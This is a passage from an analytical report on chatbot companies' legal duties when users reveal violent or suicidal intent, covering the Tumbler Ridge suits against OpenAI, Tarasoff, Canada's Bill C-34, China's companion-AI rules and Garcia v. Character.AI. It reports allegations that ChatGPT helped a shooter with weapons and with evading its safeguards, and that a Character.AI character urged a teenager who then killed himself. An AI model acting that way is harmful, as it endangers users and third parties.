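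The consequences so far seem to be bad publicity, lawsuits and an apology. Altman wrote to the community in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Most of the blame has gone to the company's leaders, the reverse of a moral crumple zone, probably because people told a newspaper about the debate. If the public had learned only that reviewers banned the account and called nobody, the reviewers would have been the obvious people to blame.

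By September there were 37 claims from victims, families and witnesses, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the newest claims on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its suit in San Francisco on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

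OpenAI had asked the court a week earlier to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia because they involved the province's police, schools, gun rules and mental health services (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that the decision not to report had been made in the United States. She also said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chats.

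Without the chats, outsiders can't judge whether the June decision was reasonable. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of them made public, with redactions for advice on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited privacy and the police investigation, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. She refused to redact possible sexual content, because a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The ruling was probably right, though it lets strangers read some of a dead teenager's most private conversations.

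OpenAI says the plaintiffs quoted the chats selectively. In a motion to dismiss, it counts over 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and over 500 suggestions that Van Rootselaar get professional help. OpenAI adds that more than 10,000 messages made no mention of the school or any plaintiff. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025, after a series of cautious replies, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she disliked the new version and would switch to another AI tool. According to OpenAI, her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent.

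These numbers help OpenAI show that its chatbot usually behaved well, but like the 100 reminders in Adam Raine's case, they are less helpful in showing that the company oversaw its users adequately. Probably few users have received 1,800 refusals, and a running count for each person would be a simple way to decide whose conversations to review. The count would work less well for someone who opened a new account, unless OpenAI could link it to the old one.

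The court will hear the motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027, a year and a day after the shooting.

### The therapist's duty in *Tarasoff*

California law requires therapists to act on some of what they hear in confidence. The rule comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the state's supreme court decided in 1976.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, decided he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

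The psychologist knew of the danger and wanted to act, but a superior overruled him, as allegedly happened at OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI, the psychologist did call the police, but that wasn't enough.

American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. It makes an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, and the court held that a therapist has one with a patient. A therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person, or who should have concluded it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. On confidentiality, the court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

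Later law narrowed the duty. In 1980 the same court found that a county had no duty to warn a neighbourhood about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child there. Since 1985 a California statute has limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states' laws vary, and some permit a warning without requiring one. A California appeal court also did not extend the duty to suicide. The divorced woman's therapist would therefore not have to warn her sister under *Tarasoff*, though the therapist would still owe the woman careful treatment.

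### Whether the duty reaches a company that reads a flagged chat

In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It makes a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

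The comparison with a therapist is fairly weak if it is based only on the reviewers. Poddar's psychologist had accepted him as a patient, could question him and could try to have him confined. The OpenAI staff had never met Van Rootselaar. They were more like the campus police, who had questioned Poddar and knew about his threat. The court held that knowing about the danger did not give those officers a duty to Tarasoff, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar.

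The plaintiffs can answer that Van Rootselaar's relationship was with the company, and she discussed her mental health with its product for months. OpenAI also had some control over her use, since it could ban her. Courts sometimes recognise new special relationships. In 2018 California's supreme court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom. However, it stressed that such relationships protect a limited community, and the victims in Tumbler Ridge may never have used ChatGPT.

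The requirement of an identifiable victim is an even bigger obstacle. If the June conversations did not identify a target, as O'Leary's letter implies, a California therapist who heard the same words would probably not have been liable for staying silent. Applying the present rule to OpenAI would therefore not have obliged it to call the police. A later conversation about a school might be different, because a court could decide that the students of one school are identifiable victims.

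The plaintiffs also have an argument that doesn't depend on *Tarasoff*. The general rule protects people who merely fail to help, but it gives less protection to those who add to the danger. If ChatGPT helped the shooter with weapons or taught her to evade its safeguards, as the plaintiffs allege, OpenAI did more than stay silent. This looks like the stronger claim, though the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the help contributed to the shooting.

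Canadian law might apply if the cases move to British Columbia. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group can override even lawyer-client confidentiality. A school could count as such a group, but the danger would still have to be imminent. The ruling permits disclosure, but it is less clear when Canadian law requires it.

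### Whether the law should require a report

Canada's privacy law does not require companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. Eby wants a national standard with a minimum threshold for reporting. He told reporters that these companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for failing to meet them.

In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante (2026) compares chatbot companies with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering, and with health professionals, who have duties to report dangerous patients. She argues that chatbot companies' incentives favour doing nothing as long as they set their own thresholds for reporting and face no penalty for mistakes.

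The comparison with banks is useful, but it supports reporting to an intermediary rather than directly to the police. Canadian banks send their reports to a financial intelligence agency, which analyses them and passes on only some. Giansante reports that Solomon and Altman discussed something like this for ChatGPT, with Canadian experts assessing flagged conversations to decide whether the police should know. These experts could ask the police whether a person had access to guns, which OpenAI's staff could not easily do. But they would also have to read many conversations by people who had done nothing wrong.

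Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told the Saskatchewan radio station 620 CKRM that Canada could pass a reporting law but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". Mass shooters are far rarer than suicidal users, so false alarms would be a bigger problem than they are for self-harm notices. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that a duty to monitor and report private conversations would raise serious concerns about privacy and Canadians' constitutional rights. It would rather regulate how companies design chatbots.

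OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. These concerns help the company defend not calling the police, but they are also valid. Suppose the divorced woman had written that she and her children would all be better off dead. A reviewer might reasonably treat this as a threat to the children. If she was only expressing despair, police could come to her door at night, and she could then have to persuade a welfare agency that she was a fit mother. She might never confide in anyone again.

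OpenAI faces legal pressure over reading users' private chats as well as over reporting too little. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action by users who say the company misled them about their privacy.

Van Rootselaar's reported remark about switching to another AI tool suggests that users who feel watched will leave, which is a drawback of any reporting duty. It also supports Eby's demand that every company meet the same threshold, since a strict rule for ChatGPT alone would push dangerous users towards services with laxer rules. Even a national rule would not reach someone running a downloaded model on a home computer.

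A reporting duty seems justified if it applies only when a trained person has read the conversation and believes there is a serious risk to someone's life. It would not require anyone to monitor more conversations than they do now. It would have covered the June 2025 account only if the alarmed reviewers had the final say, so the law would also need to prevent executives from overruling reviewers without a written reason.

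### Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and chatbots. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

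*Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler, lists no duty to report users to the police. Chatbot companies would have to publish their criteria and processes, "if any", for telling the police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury, along with statistics on the reports they made. This would turn OpenAI's promise of transparency into a legal duty, but a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

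The bill also requires the chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to do something that could cause death or serious injury. It must direct the user to a crisis service that is currently open and staffed by people. This might help the divorced woman, though her remark about her children may be too indirect to trigger it. Van Rootselaar had reportedly received more than 500 suggestions to seek professional help, so another would probably have made little difference.

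| Rule | What triggers it | What follows | Would the June 2025 account have met it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test in June 2025 | Credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others | Referral to the police | No, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI's test by February 2026 | Potential risk of imminent violence, even with no stated target, means or timing | Referral to the police | Yes, according to OpenAI |
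| California's rule for therapists | Serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim | Reasonable steps to protect the victim | Probably not, if she named no target |
| Emergency measures in Bill C-34 | A stated intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure | The chatbot interrupts and offers a crisis service | Uncertain, because she described scenarios |

Critics think the bill will increase police reports anyway. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article in the Epoch Times, argues that unclear duties, backed by penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue, will push companies to monitor and disclose more conversations. According to Osler, the bill would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. But a chatbot can't interrupt a dangerous conversation unless software checks for one, and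 a nervous company may well decide that reporting it to the police is the safest way to show it took the danger seriously. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights involved.

By 5 December 2026 the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the minister can decide which ones pass. Deleting the words "if any" would be a modest change that would require every large chatbot company to have a written rule for calling the police, and the public could see how often it called them.

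## China's rules on human takeover and guardians

Canada's Bill C-34 would make a chatbot direct a suicidal user to a crisis service. China's draft rules would have gone further by requiring the chatbot company to have a person take over the conversation. The final rules, published less than four months later, dropped that requirement. They kept a duty to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact and extended it to more situations.

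China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services cover chatbots that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the draft for comment on 27 December 2025 in *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025). Five government bodies issued the final text on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. The full English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* and the full Japanese translation in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), from the law firm City-Yuwa, agree on the points that matter here.

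### What changed between the draft and the final text

Under Article 11 of the draft, a chatbot that detected a serious threat to a user's life, health or property had to comfort the user, encourage them to seek help and offer professional assistance. If the user clearly said they intended to attempt suicide or self-harm, a person had to take over the conversation, and the company had to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

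Article 13 of the final text still requires a comforting reply to a user in an extreme emotional state. When a user clearly says they intend to kill or harm themselves, the company must take "necessary intervention measures such as providing corresponding assistance" and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. A company could still have a human take over the conversation, but it could probably also comply by having the chatbot offer a crisis line.

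| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear statement of suicidal intent | A person takes over, and the company calls the contact | The company offers help or intervenes in another way, and calls the contact |
| Major financial loss | Comfort and professional help; a call to the contact if the user is older | Help or other intervention, and a call to the contact, whatever the user's age |
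| Who must name a contact | Minors and older users | Apparently all users |
| Simulated relatives | Banned for older users | Banned for minors |
| Fines set by the measures | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The draft also required a company that found a "major safety hazard" in a user to restrict or end that person's service and report to the authorities. The wording was vague, but a Chinese company might well have broken this rule if it had banned a user for describing gun violence and told nobody, as OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The equivalent article in the final text covers dangerous services instead of dangerous users and doesn't mention reporting.

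Neither version would have required a person to step into the divorced woman's conversation. She wrote that her children would manage better without her, but she did not clearly say that she intended to kill herself. At most, the rules would have required the chatbot to comfort her and encourage her to seek help, which it did.

### What a takeover would demand

If she had instead been talking to a companion chatbot for months and one night told it explicitly that she was going to kill herself, the draft would have required a person at the company to take over the conversation. It set no time limit and required no qualifications, so a customer service agent who joined two hours later might have met the requirement.

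A useful takeover would need someone on duty at all hours. Staffing one desk takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. Larger services would need many more. As a rough illustration, suppose that 0.15 per cent of users need a takeover each week, in line with OpenAI's estimate of suicidal risk among ChatGPT users, and that each takeover lasts 45 minutes.

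| Weekly users | Takeovers a week | Average number under way at once | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 | 0.7 | 5, to keep one person on duty |
| 1 million | 1,500 | 7 | 28 |
| 100 million | 150,000 | 670 | 2,800 |

These figures are based on staff being busy every minute of their shifts and the software never raising a false alarm. The real numbers would be higher unless companion chatbot users are suicidal less often than ChatGPT users, which seems unlikely.

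False alarms would be especially awkward in companion apps because so much of the conversation is fiction. In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026), a columnist who has tried AI lovers describes a role-play in which the chatbot is an emperor and the user is his only concubine. A concubine in a palace drama could easily threaten to take poison. If the software flagged this as a real threat, a company employee would interrupt the role-play to ask the user whether she was safe.

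The employee would also need to know how to ask about suicide and how to reach emergency services in the user's city. She would have to read and write the user's language well enough to notice a hint, and a national service in China would have some users who write in Tibetan or Uyghur.

At the handover, the employee would have a minute or two to understand a relationship that had lasted for months, so she would probably depend on a summary written by software. If she wrote under her own name, the companion would disappear at the worst moment. If she wrote as the companion, she would be deceiving the user, and the notice that the user was talking to an AI, which both versions of the rules require, would be false.

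The draft did not require the user's consent to a takeover. A company could have asked for it at registration, when few people read the terms, or during the crisis, when the user might refuse. A company that hired an outside crisis service might have had to get consent in advance, because the draft barred companies from sharing conversations with third parties without the user's express consent unless another law allowed it.

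### Whether a stranger would help

*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports a more basic objection from Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale. Daum argued that the user thinks the conversation is private, and that the sudden arrival of another person could make the crisis worse. Singer and Sheehan call the takeover duty "logistically complicated" but find the instinct behind it understandable.

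Daum's worry is plausible, especially for someone who chose a chatbot to avoid talking to people. Such a user would lose the companion and discover at the same time that the company had been monitoring the conversation. Other users who heard about it might avoid saying anything clearly enough to trigger a takeover, and the company would then know less about them.

There is still a good case for takeover. The draft reserved it for people who had clearly said they meant to harm themselves, when doing too little is most dangerous. A trained person can find out whether the user has already taken something, call an ambulance and keep talking until it arrives. They can also respond in the middle of the night, when many emergency contacts are asleep. If it is a false alarm, they can clear it up with a question or two, which is less disruptive than sending a frightening message to the user's mother.

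Takeover also does well on the five questions about an overseer. The employee can see the conversation and act on it at once, and she can judge it if she has the right training. The company would have trouble claiming that nobody knew. But if a user she had known for only ten minutes died, the employee would be an obvious person to blame, and the draft did not protect her.

Much of Daum's objection is to how suddenly the counsellor arrives, which a company could avoid. The chatbot could tell the user that a counsellor was on duty and ask whether she wanted to talk to one. If she agreed, most of the consent problem would go away too. The hard case is a user who refuses, because forcing a counsellor on her could drive her away, while respecting her refusal could leave her alone with the chatbot. No published trial seems to have compared these two approaches, so a rule requiring companies to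 offer a takeover would have been easier to defend than one requiring them to impose it.

### Why the duty disappeared

The regulators do not seem to have publicly explained the change. Geopolitechs groups it with other requirements that they relaxed, such as a fixed yearly audit of how companies handle minors' data, and infers that they took a more pragmatic approach that leaves companies some flexibility. This is a reasonable guess about their reasons.

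Cost could well have been a factor. After the draft came out, Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that turning the draft into practical compliance measures would be "extremely difficult", though its example was the special mode for minors, not human takeover.

Chinese scholars who have discussed the final rules don't settle the question either. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise several weaknesses in the final text but don't mention the dropped takeover duty. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, says in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that the proper limits of companies' intervention still need defining, and that the difficulty is protecting users while respecting their autonomy. That resembles Daum's concern, but Xin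 was describing an open problem, not explaining the regulators' motives.

Takeover could return through a technical standard, which could define "necessary intervention measures" to include a person who responds within a set number of minutes. Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese regulators often write general duties into a regulation and leave the details to technical standards. By February 2026, the main cybersecurity standards committee had asked for submissions on a standard to accompany these rules. In July, an official at a national standards institute said that supporting standards still needed work, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

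### An emergency contact for every user

The final rules drop the draft's requirement for human takeover, so the guardian or emergency contact is the only person they clearly bring into an individual crisis. The draft required only minors and older people to name one at registration. Under Article 12 of the final rules, companies must require users in general to provide "necessary information", such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, by comparison, is optional.

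The word "necessary" leaves some room for a company to argue that it doesn't need a contact for a healthy thirty-year-old. Dong and Wang may read the article this way, because they propose requiring contacts from users with intellectual disabilities or mental illness, which would be redundant if every user already had to name someone.

The compulsory approach fits a broader difference that Xin (2026) describes in *价值嵌入与程序防御* between the Chinese draft and the AI companion laws of New York and California. According to Xin, the American laws leave a person's relationship with a chatbot to individual choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats that relationship as part of the person's real social relationships.

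Requiring users to name a contact could help people who would never volunteer one, such as someone hiding suicidal thoughts from their family. But the name a user enters to get through registration may be false or years out of date. The rules don't require companies to verify it or to ask the contact's permission. They also make no provision for users who have nobody to name.

The duty to call the user's contact applies to financial losses as well as suicide. If a man tells his AI companion that he has lost the family's savings on shares, Article 13 appears to require the company to contact his wife if he named her as his contact. The draft would have required this only for older users, who are frequent targets of fraud. For other adults it seems excessive, since the man might reasonably want to tell his wife himself, and an unexpected call could make the situation dangerous.

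The final text doesn't specify what the company should tell the contact. It forbids sharing users' conversations with third parties without express consent, unless the law provides otherwise, so a cautious company would probably send a short warning like the one the woman's sister would get from OpenAI. The text makes no exception for a violent contact. A company that knew of the danger could perhaps call the safer person under the wording "guardian or emergency contact", if the user had named both.

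Companies may also apply the duty more loosely than its wording allows. The Beijing office of Han Kun Law Offices (2026) tells clients in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that they must contact the guardian or emergency contact "when necessary", a condition that Article 13 doesn't contain. If companies follow this reading, somebody has to decide when contact is necessary, and that should be a trained person when the user is suicidal.

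### Guardians of minors, and older users

The final rules are strictest for children. No company may offer a minor a virtual relative or romantic partner, even if the parents agree. A child under 14 needs a parent's or guardian's consent to use other emotional chatbots. Companies must take effective steps to identify minors and must normally move them into a special mode with time limits and regular reminders of the real world.

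A guardian must be able to:

- receive alerts about safety risks;
- see an overview of how the child uses the service;
- block particular characters;
- restrict spending.

An overview gives less detail than a transcript, so a parent might learn that their fifteen-year-old talks to one character for three hours every night, but not what they talk about. This seems a fair compromise for ordinary use. In an emergency, it leaves the parent in much the same position as one who receives OpenAI's notice.

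The draft had relied more on parents. It would have let any minor use an emotional companion with a guardian's explicit consent, and let the guardian have the child's past conversations deleted. The outright ban on virtual partners protects children whose parents would have consented without checking what they were agreeing to. But teenagers aged 14 or over no longer need consent to use the chatbots that remain legal, which could include one that plays a devoted friend.

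One worry is isolation. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20 per cent said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people.

The final text dropped some of the draft's specific protections for older users. The draft would have required companies to encourage them to name an emergency contact and to notify that person of threats to the user's health or money. It would also have banned companies from simulating the user's relatives. The final text requires companies to guide older people in healthy use, display risks prominently and respond promptly to their questions and requests for help. The general duty to call a contact still covers them. Without the ban, companies may let a widow talk to an imitation of her husband, which would comfort some people but be hard for others to stop.

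Dong and Wang object that the rules define vulnerability by age alone, so a man of 35 with severe depression gets no special protection. They suggest a risk assessment before a user can open the most immersive features. It would be modelled on the checks banks make before selling someone a risky investment. High-risk users would face limits or human intervention, and anyone could appeal the result to a human reviewer.

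The idea is attractive, but companion apps would have to collect information about people's mental illnesses, and some users would lie. Dong and Wang also want the contact's consent before a user with a mental illness can have an AI companion, but they insist that the contact should not control access. These positions seem hard to reconcile, because a contact who can refuse consent can block access.

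### Chatbots outside the rules

The rules exclude customer service, general question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, as long as the service doesn't involve sustained emotional interaction. Help with a job application would normally be excluded, even if the user mentioned that she was in despair. The company would have a weaker claim to the exclusion if she returned every night for a month to talk about her despair.

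Nobody has defined precisely when a conversation counts as emotional. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar involved in drafting Chinese standards, that would require two of three conditions: the system is actively recognising emotions, the results affect its replies, and it answers in a structured, empathetic style. Most large chatbots could meet all three when a user is upset. Hong made the proposal before the final text added the word "sustained", which probably means the rules don't cover a single night of distress. This makes the rules less burdensome for companies, but suicidal people also confide in chatbots that weren't built for companionship.

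### Fines, and a summons for the person in charge

The internet regulator leads enforcement. If no other law sets a penalty, officials can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, they must order it to stop the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If a violation has harmed someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

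The fines are small compared with the cost of staffing. Keeping one crisis desk occupied around the clock takes 4.2 employees, who would cost more than twice the maximum fine at an assumed 100,000 yuan a year each. A company that cared only about fines would leave the desk empty, so the power to close the service matters much more.

Officials can also summon the company's legal representative, the person Chinese law requires it to name to act on its behalf, or its principal person in charge if the service has serious safety risks or a safety incident occurs. In its letter about Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI did not name anyone who had decided against calling the police, but a Chinese regulator could make a particular executive explain such a decision in person. In June 2025, before these rules existed, the Shanghai regulator summoned the chat app Zhumengdao over vulgar content that harmed minors,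 according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Dong and Wang cite Chinese media reports that Zhumengdao was one of the apps that had led a ten-year-old girl to injure herself.

The person summoned must explain what happened, but only to officials. The rules give a user's family no part in the meeting and don't require anyone to publish what happened. Companies must also submit a safety assessment before launching such a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how they identify and respond to users in extreme situations. Provincial regulators could therefore learn how quickly companies call emergency contacts, and could publish the figures without revealing any conversation.

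### What companies have done since July

The first visible effect was that large companies withdrew their companions. Tencent removed the feature from its Yuanbao chatbot at the end of June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed in July, ending services that let people build and talk to their own characters. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) explains that companies called these role-playing chatbots "agents", and that agents that do shopping or other tasks were not affected.

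The rules may not have been the only cause. Doubao told users it was adjusting its product, and an industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought the companies also wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. The takeover duty can't have been the direct reason, since regulators had dropped it in April.

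ByteDance stayed in the market. Sixth Tone reports that Doubao gave users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app. Other companion apps reported many new users from Doubao and Qwen, and began checking users' identity documents. Each of these apps may be better or worse prepared for a crisis than a general assistant.

The closures were abrupt for people who had become attached. Qwen announced on 4 July that it would remove its humanlike characters on 10 July and that users would lose their past conversations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*. The rules require advance notice when a service ends, but they set no minimum period and don't require human follow-up. The Therabot researchers, by contrast, build a hand-off into the end of their studies. Zhang describes users mourning one of the most important parts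 of their lives. One woman said other people called her melodramatic when she complained about her misfortunes, and that only AI listened.

News coverage in July reported no fines or summonses under the new rules, which had been in force for only a couple of weeks. It is unclear whether regulators have penalised anyone since. There also seem to be no public figures on how many users have named an emergency contact or how often companies have called one.

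## Character.AI and laws that hold the company responsible

Chinese regulators can summon the head of a chatbot company to explain a death, but in the United States bereaved families have often had to sue for an explanation. Megan Garcia was one of the first to do so. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She argued that the fault lay in how the company had designed the app, so her case did not depend on anyone there having read his messages.

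### What Garcia alleged

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), a ruling on whether the case could proceed, sets out Garcia's allegations. The court had to treat them as true at that stage, and no trial has tested them.

Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked to several characters, including one presented as a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of these conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with the character Daenerys and could not go a day without her.

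Sewell's parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media. Sewell had more supervision than most teenagers, but neither his parents nor the therapist knew about his most important conversations. On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told Daenerys that he could come home to her right away. The character urged him to, and moments later he killed himself.

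Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had built a chatbot model called LaMDA as Google engineers. In 2021 Google refused to release LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left to start the company. Google later supplied the company with computing power. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men. Garcia alleged that the founders set up the company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand.

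Product liability claims allege a manufacturing defect, a defective design or a failure to warn, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads*. Garcia alleged the last two. Under strict liability, she would not have had to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and caused the death. The usual reason for this rule, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, is that manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries because the people who get hurt are powerless to protect themselves. Garcia's other claims included negligence, which does require carelessness, and deceptive trade practices.

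### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's words are speech that users have a First Amendment right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person still makes an expressive choice after handing a decision to an AI.

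Free-speech advocates criticized this part of the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also says Conway got it wrong. The critics may still win the argument, because she postponed deciding the question.

Conway then had to decide whether Character.AI was a product. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so a reader can't bring a product liability claim over what a novel says. She held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages, offering no way to report a problem or filter out indecent content, and giving characters human mannerisms such as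 stuttering.

The distinction is useful but hard to apply. An age check is clearly part of the design. A character's claim to be a real person is made in words, but it may also result from a design decision about how characters should behave. Later defendants will probably argue that as much of their product as possible is expression.

On negligence, the defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Conway found no authority for basing such a relationship on the company's control over its app. But Florida law also imposes a duty on defendants whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others that they can control, and she held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that releasing the app created such a risk. Other states have different rules, but basing the duty on foreseeable risk avoids the comparison with a therapist, which is a serious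 problem for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs.

The claims against Google also survived. Conway found it plausible that Google had supplied a component of the product, and that it had knowingly helped to distribute something defective, since its own researchers had studied the dangers of LaMDA. The founders didn't live in Florida, so to bring them before the court, Garcia would have had to show that they dominated the company so completely that it had no real separate existence, and that they had used it improperly. Conway left that question open so that Garcia could gather evidence. The only claim she rejected outright was for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

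### What the settlement left undecided

Garcia's case never reached a jury, because a court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that she had agreed to settle with Character.AI, both founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Dawn reported that the settlements covered suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the parties did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

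No court has decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, or whether Google and the founders shared responsibility. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning, but a ruling by one federal trial judge doesn't bind them.

Settling may have been the right choice for the families, who avoided years of litigation they could have lost. It is less satisfactory as a way to hold the defendants accountable, because although they may have paid a lot, they did not have to explain in open court why an app with romantic characters was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds.

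### Responsibility for a design and for a conversation

A company is responsible for a particular conversation only if someone there had some knowledge of it and some control over it, as OpenAI's reviewers do when they open a flagged chat. A company can also be responsible for design choices it made before the user typed anything, such as whether a character may flirt with a 14-year-old or deny being a machine.

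Garcia's lawyers relied on the second kind. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes their argument that the defendants had designed a chatbot which they knew, or should have known, "would do these things". The company's staff could have predicted that some lonely teenagers would fall in love with a character and that some of them would be suicidal, even though nobody there could have predicted the last message Sewell received.

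Designers therefore need to know what kinds of things users write, but they can learn this from simulated conversations without reading any one person's messages. For example, suppose that a companion app has 10 million weekly users and that 0.15 per cent of them, or 15,000 people, show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. Spending ten minutes reading about each of them would take 2,500 hours a week, the work of more than 60 full-time reviewers. If tests show that the chatbot replies badly to 4 per cent of such people, and engineers reduce this to 1 per cent, 450 fewer people a week get a bad reply. The change also helps people whose messages no detector would have flagged.

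But it leaves 150 people a week with a bad reply, and even a good reply does not by itself keep a person safe. A better-designed app might have refused to play Sewell's girlfriend, but he would still have needed an adult to know how he felt.

The two kinds of responsibility also overlap. If a company gives a suicidal user no way to reach a person, a court could treat that as a design defect, and the Raines make a similar complaint about ChatGPT. A company can be responsible for its design even if nobody reads the conversations, but that responsibility may require it to employ people to read them. It would also have to study at least a sample of real conversations, because simulated users don't fall in love with a chatbot as some real users do.

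### Twelve state laws on companion chatbots

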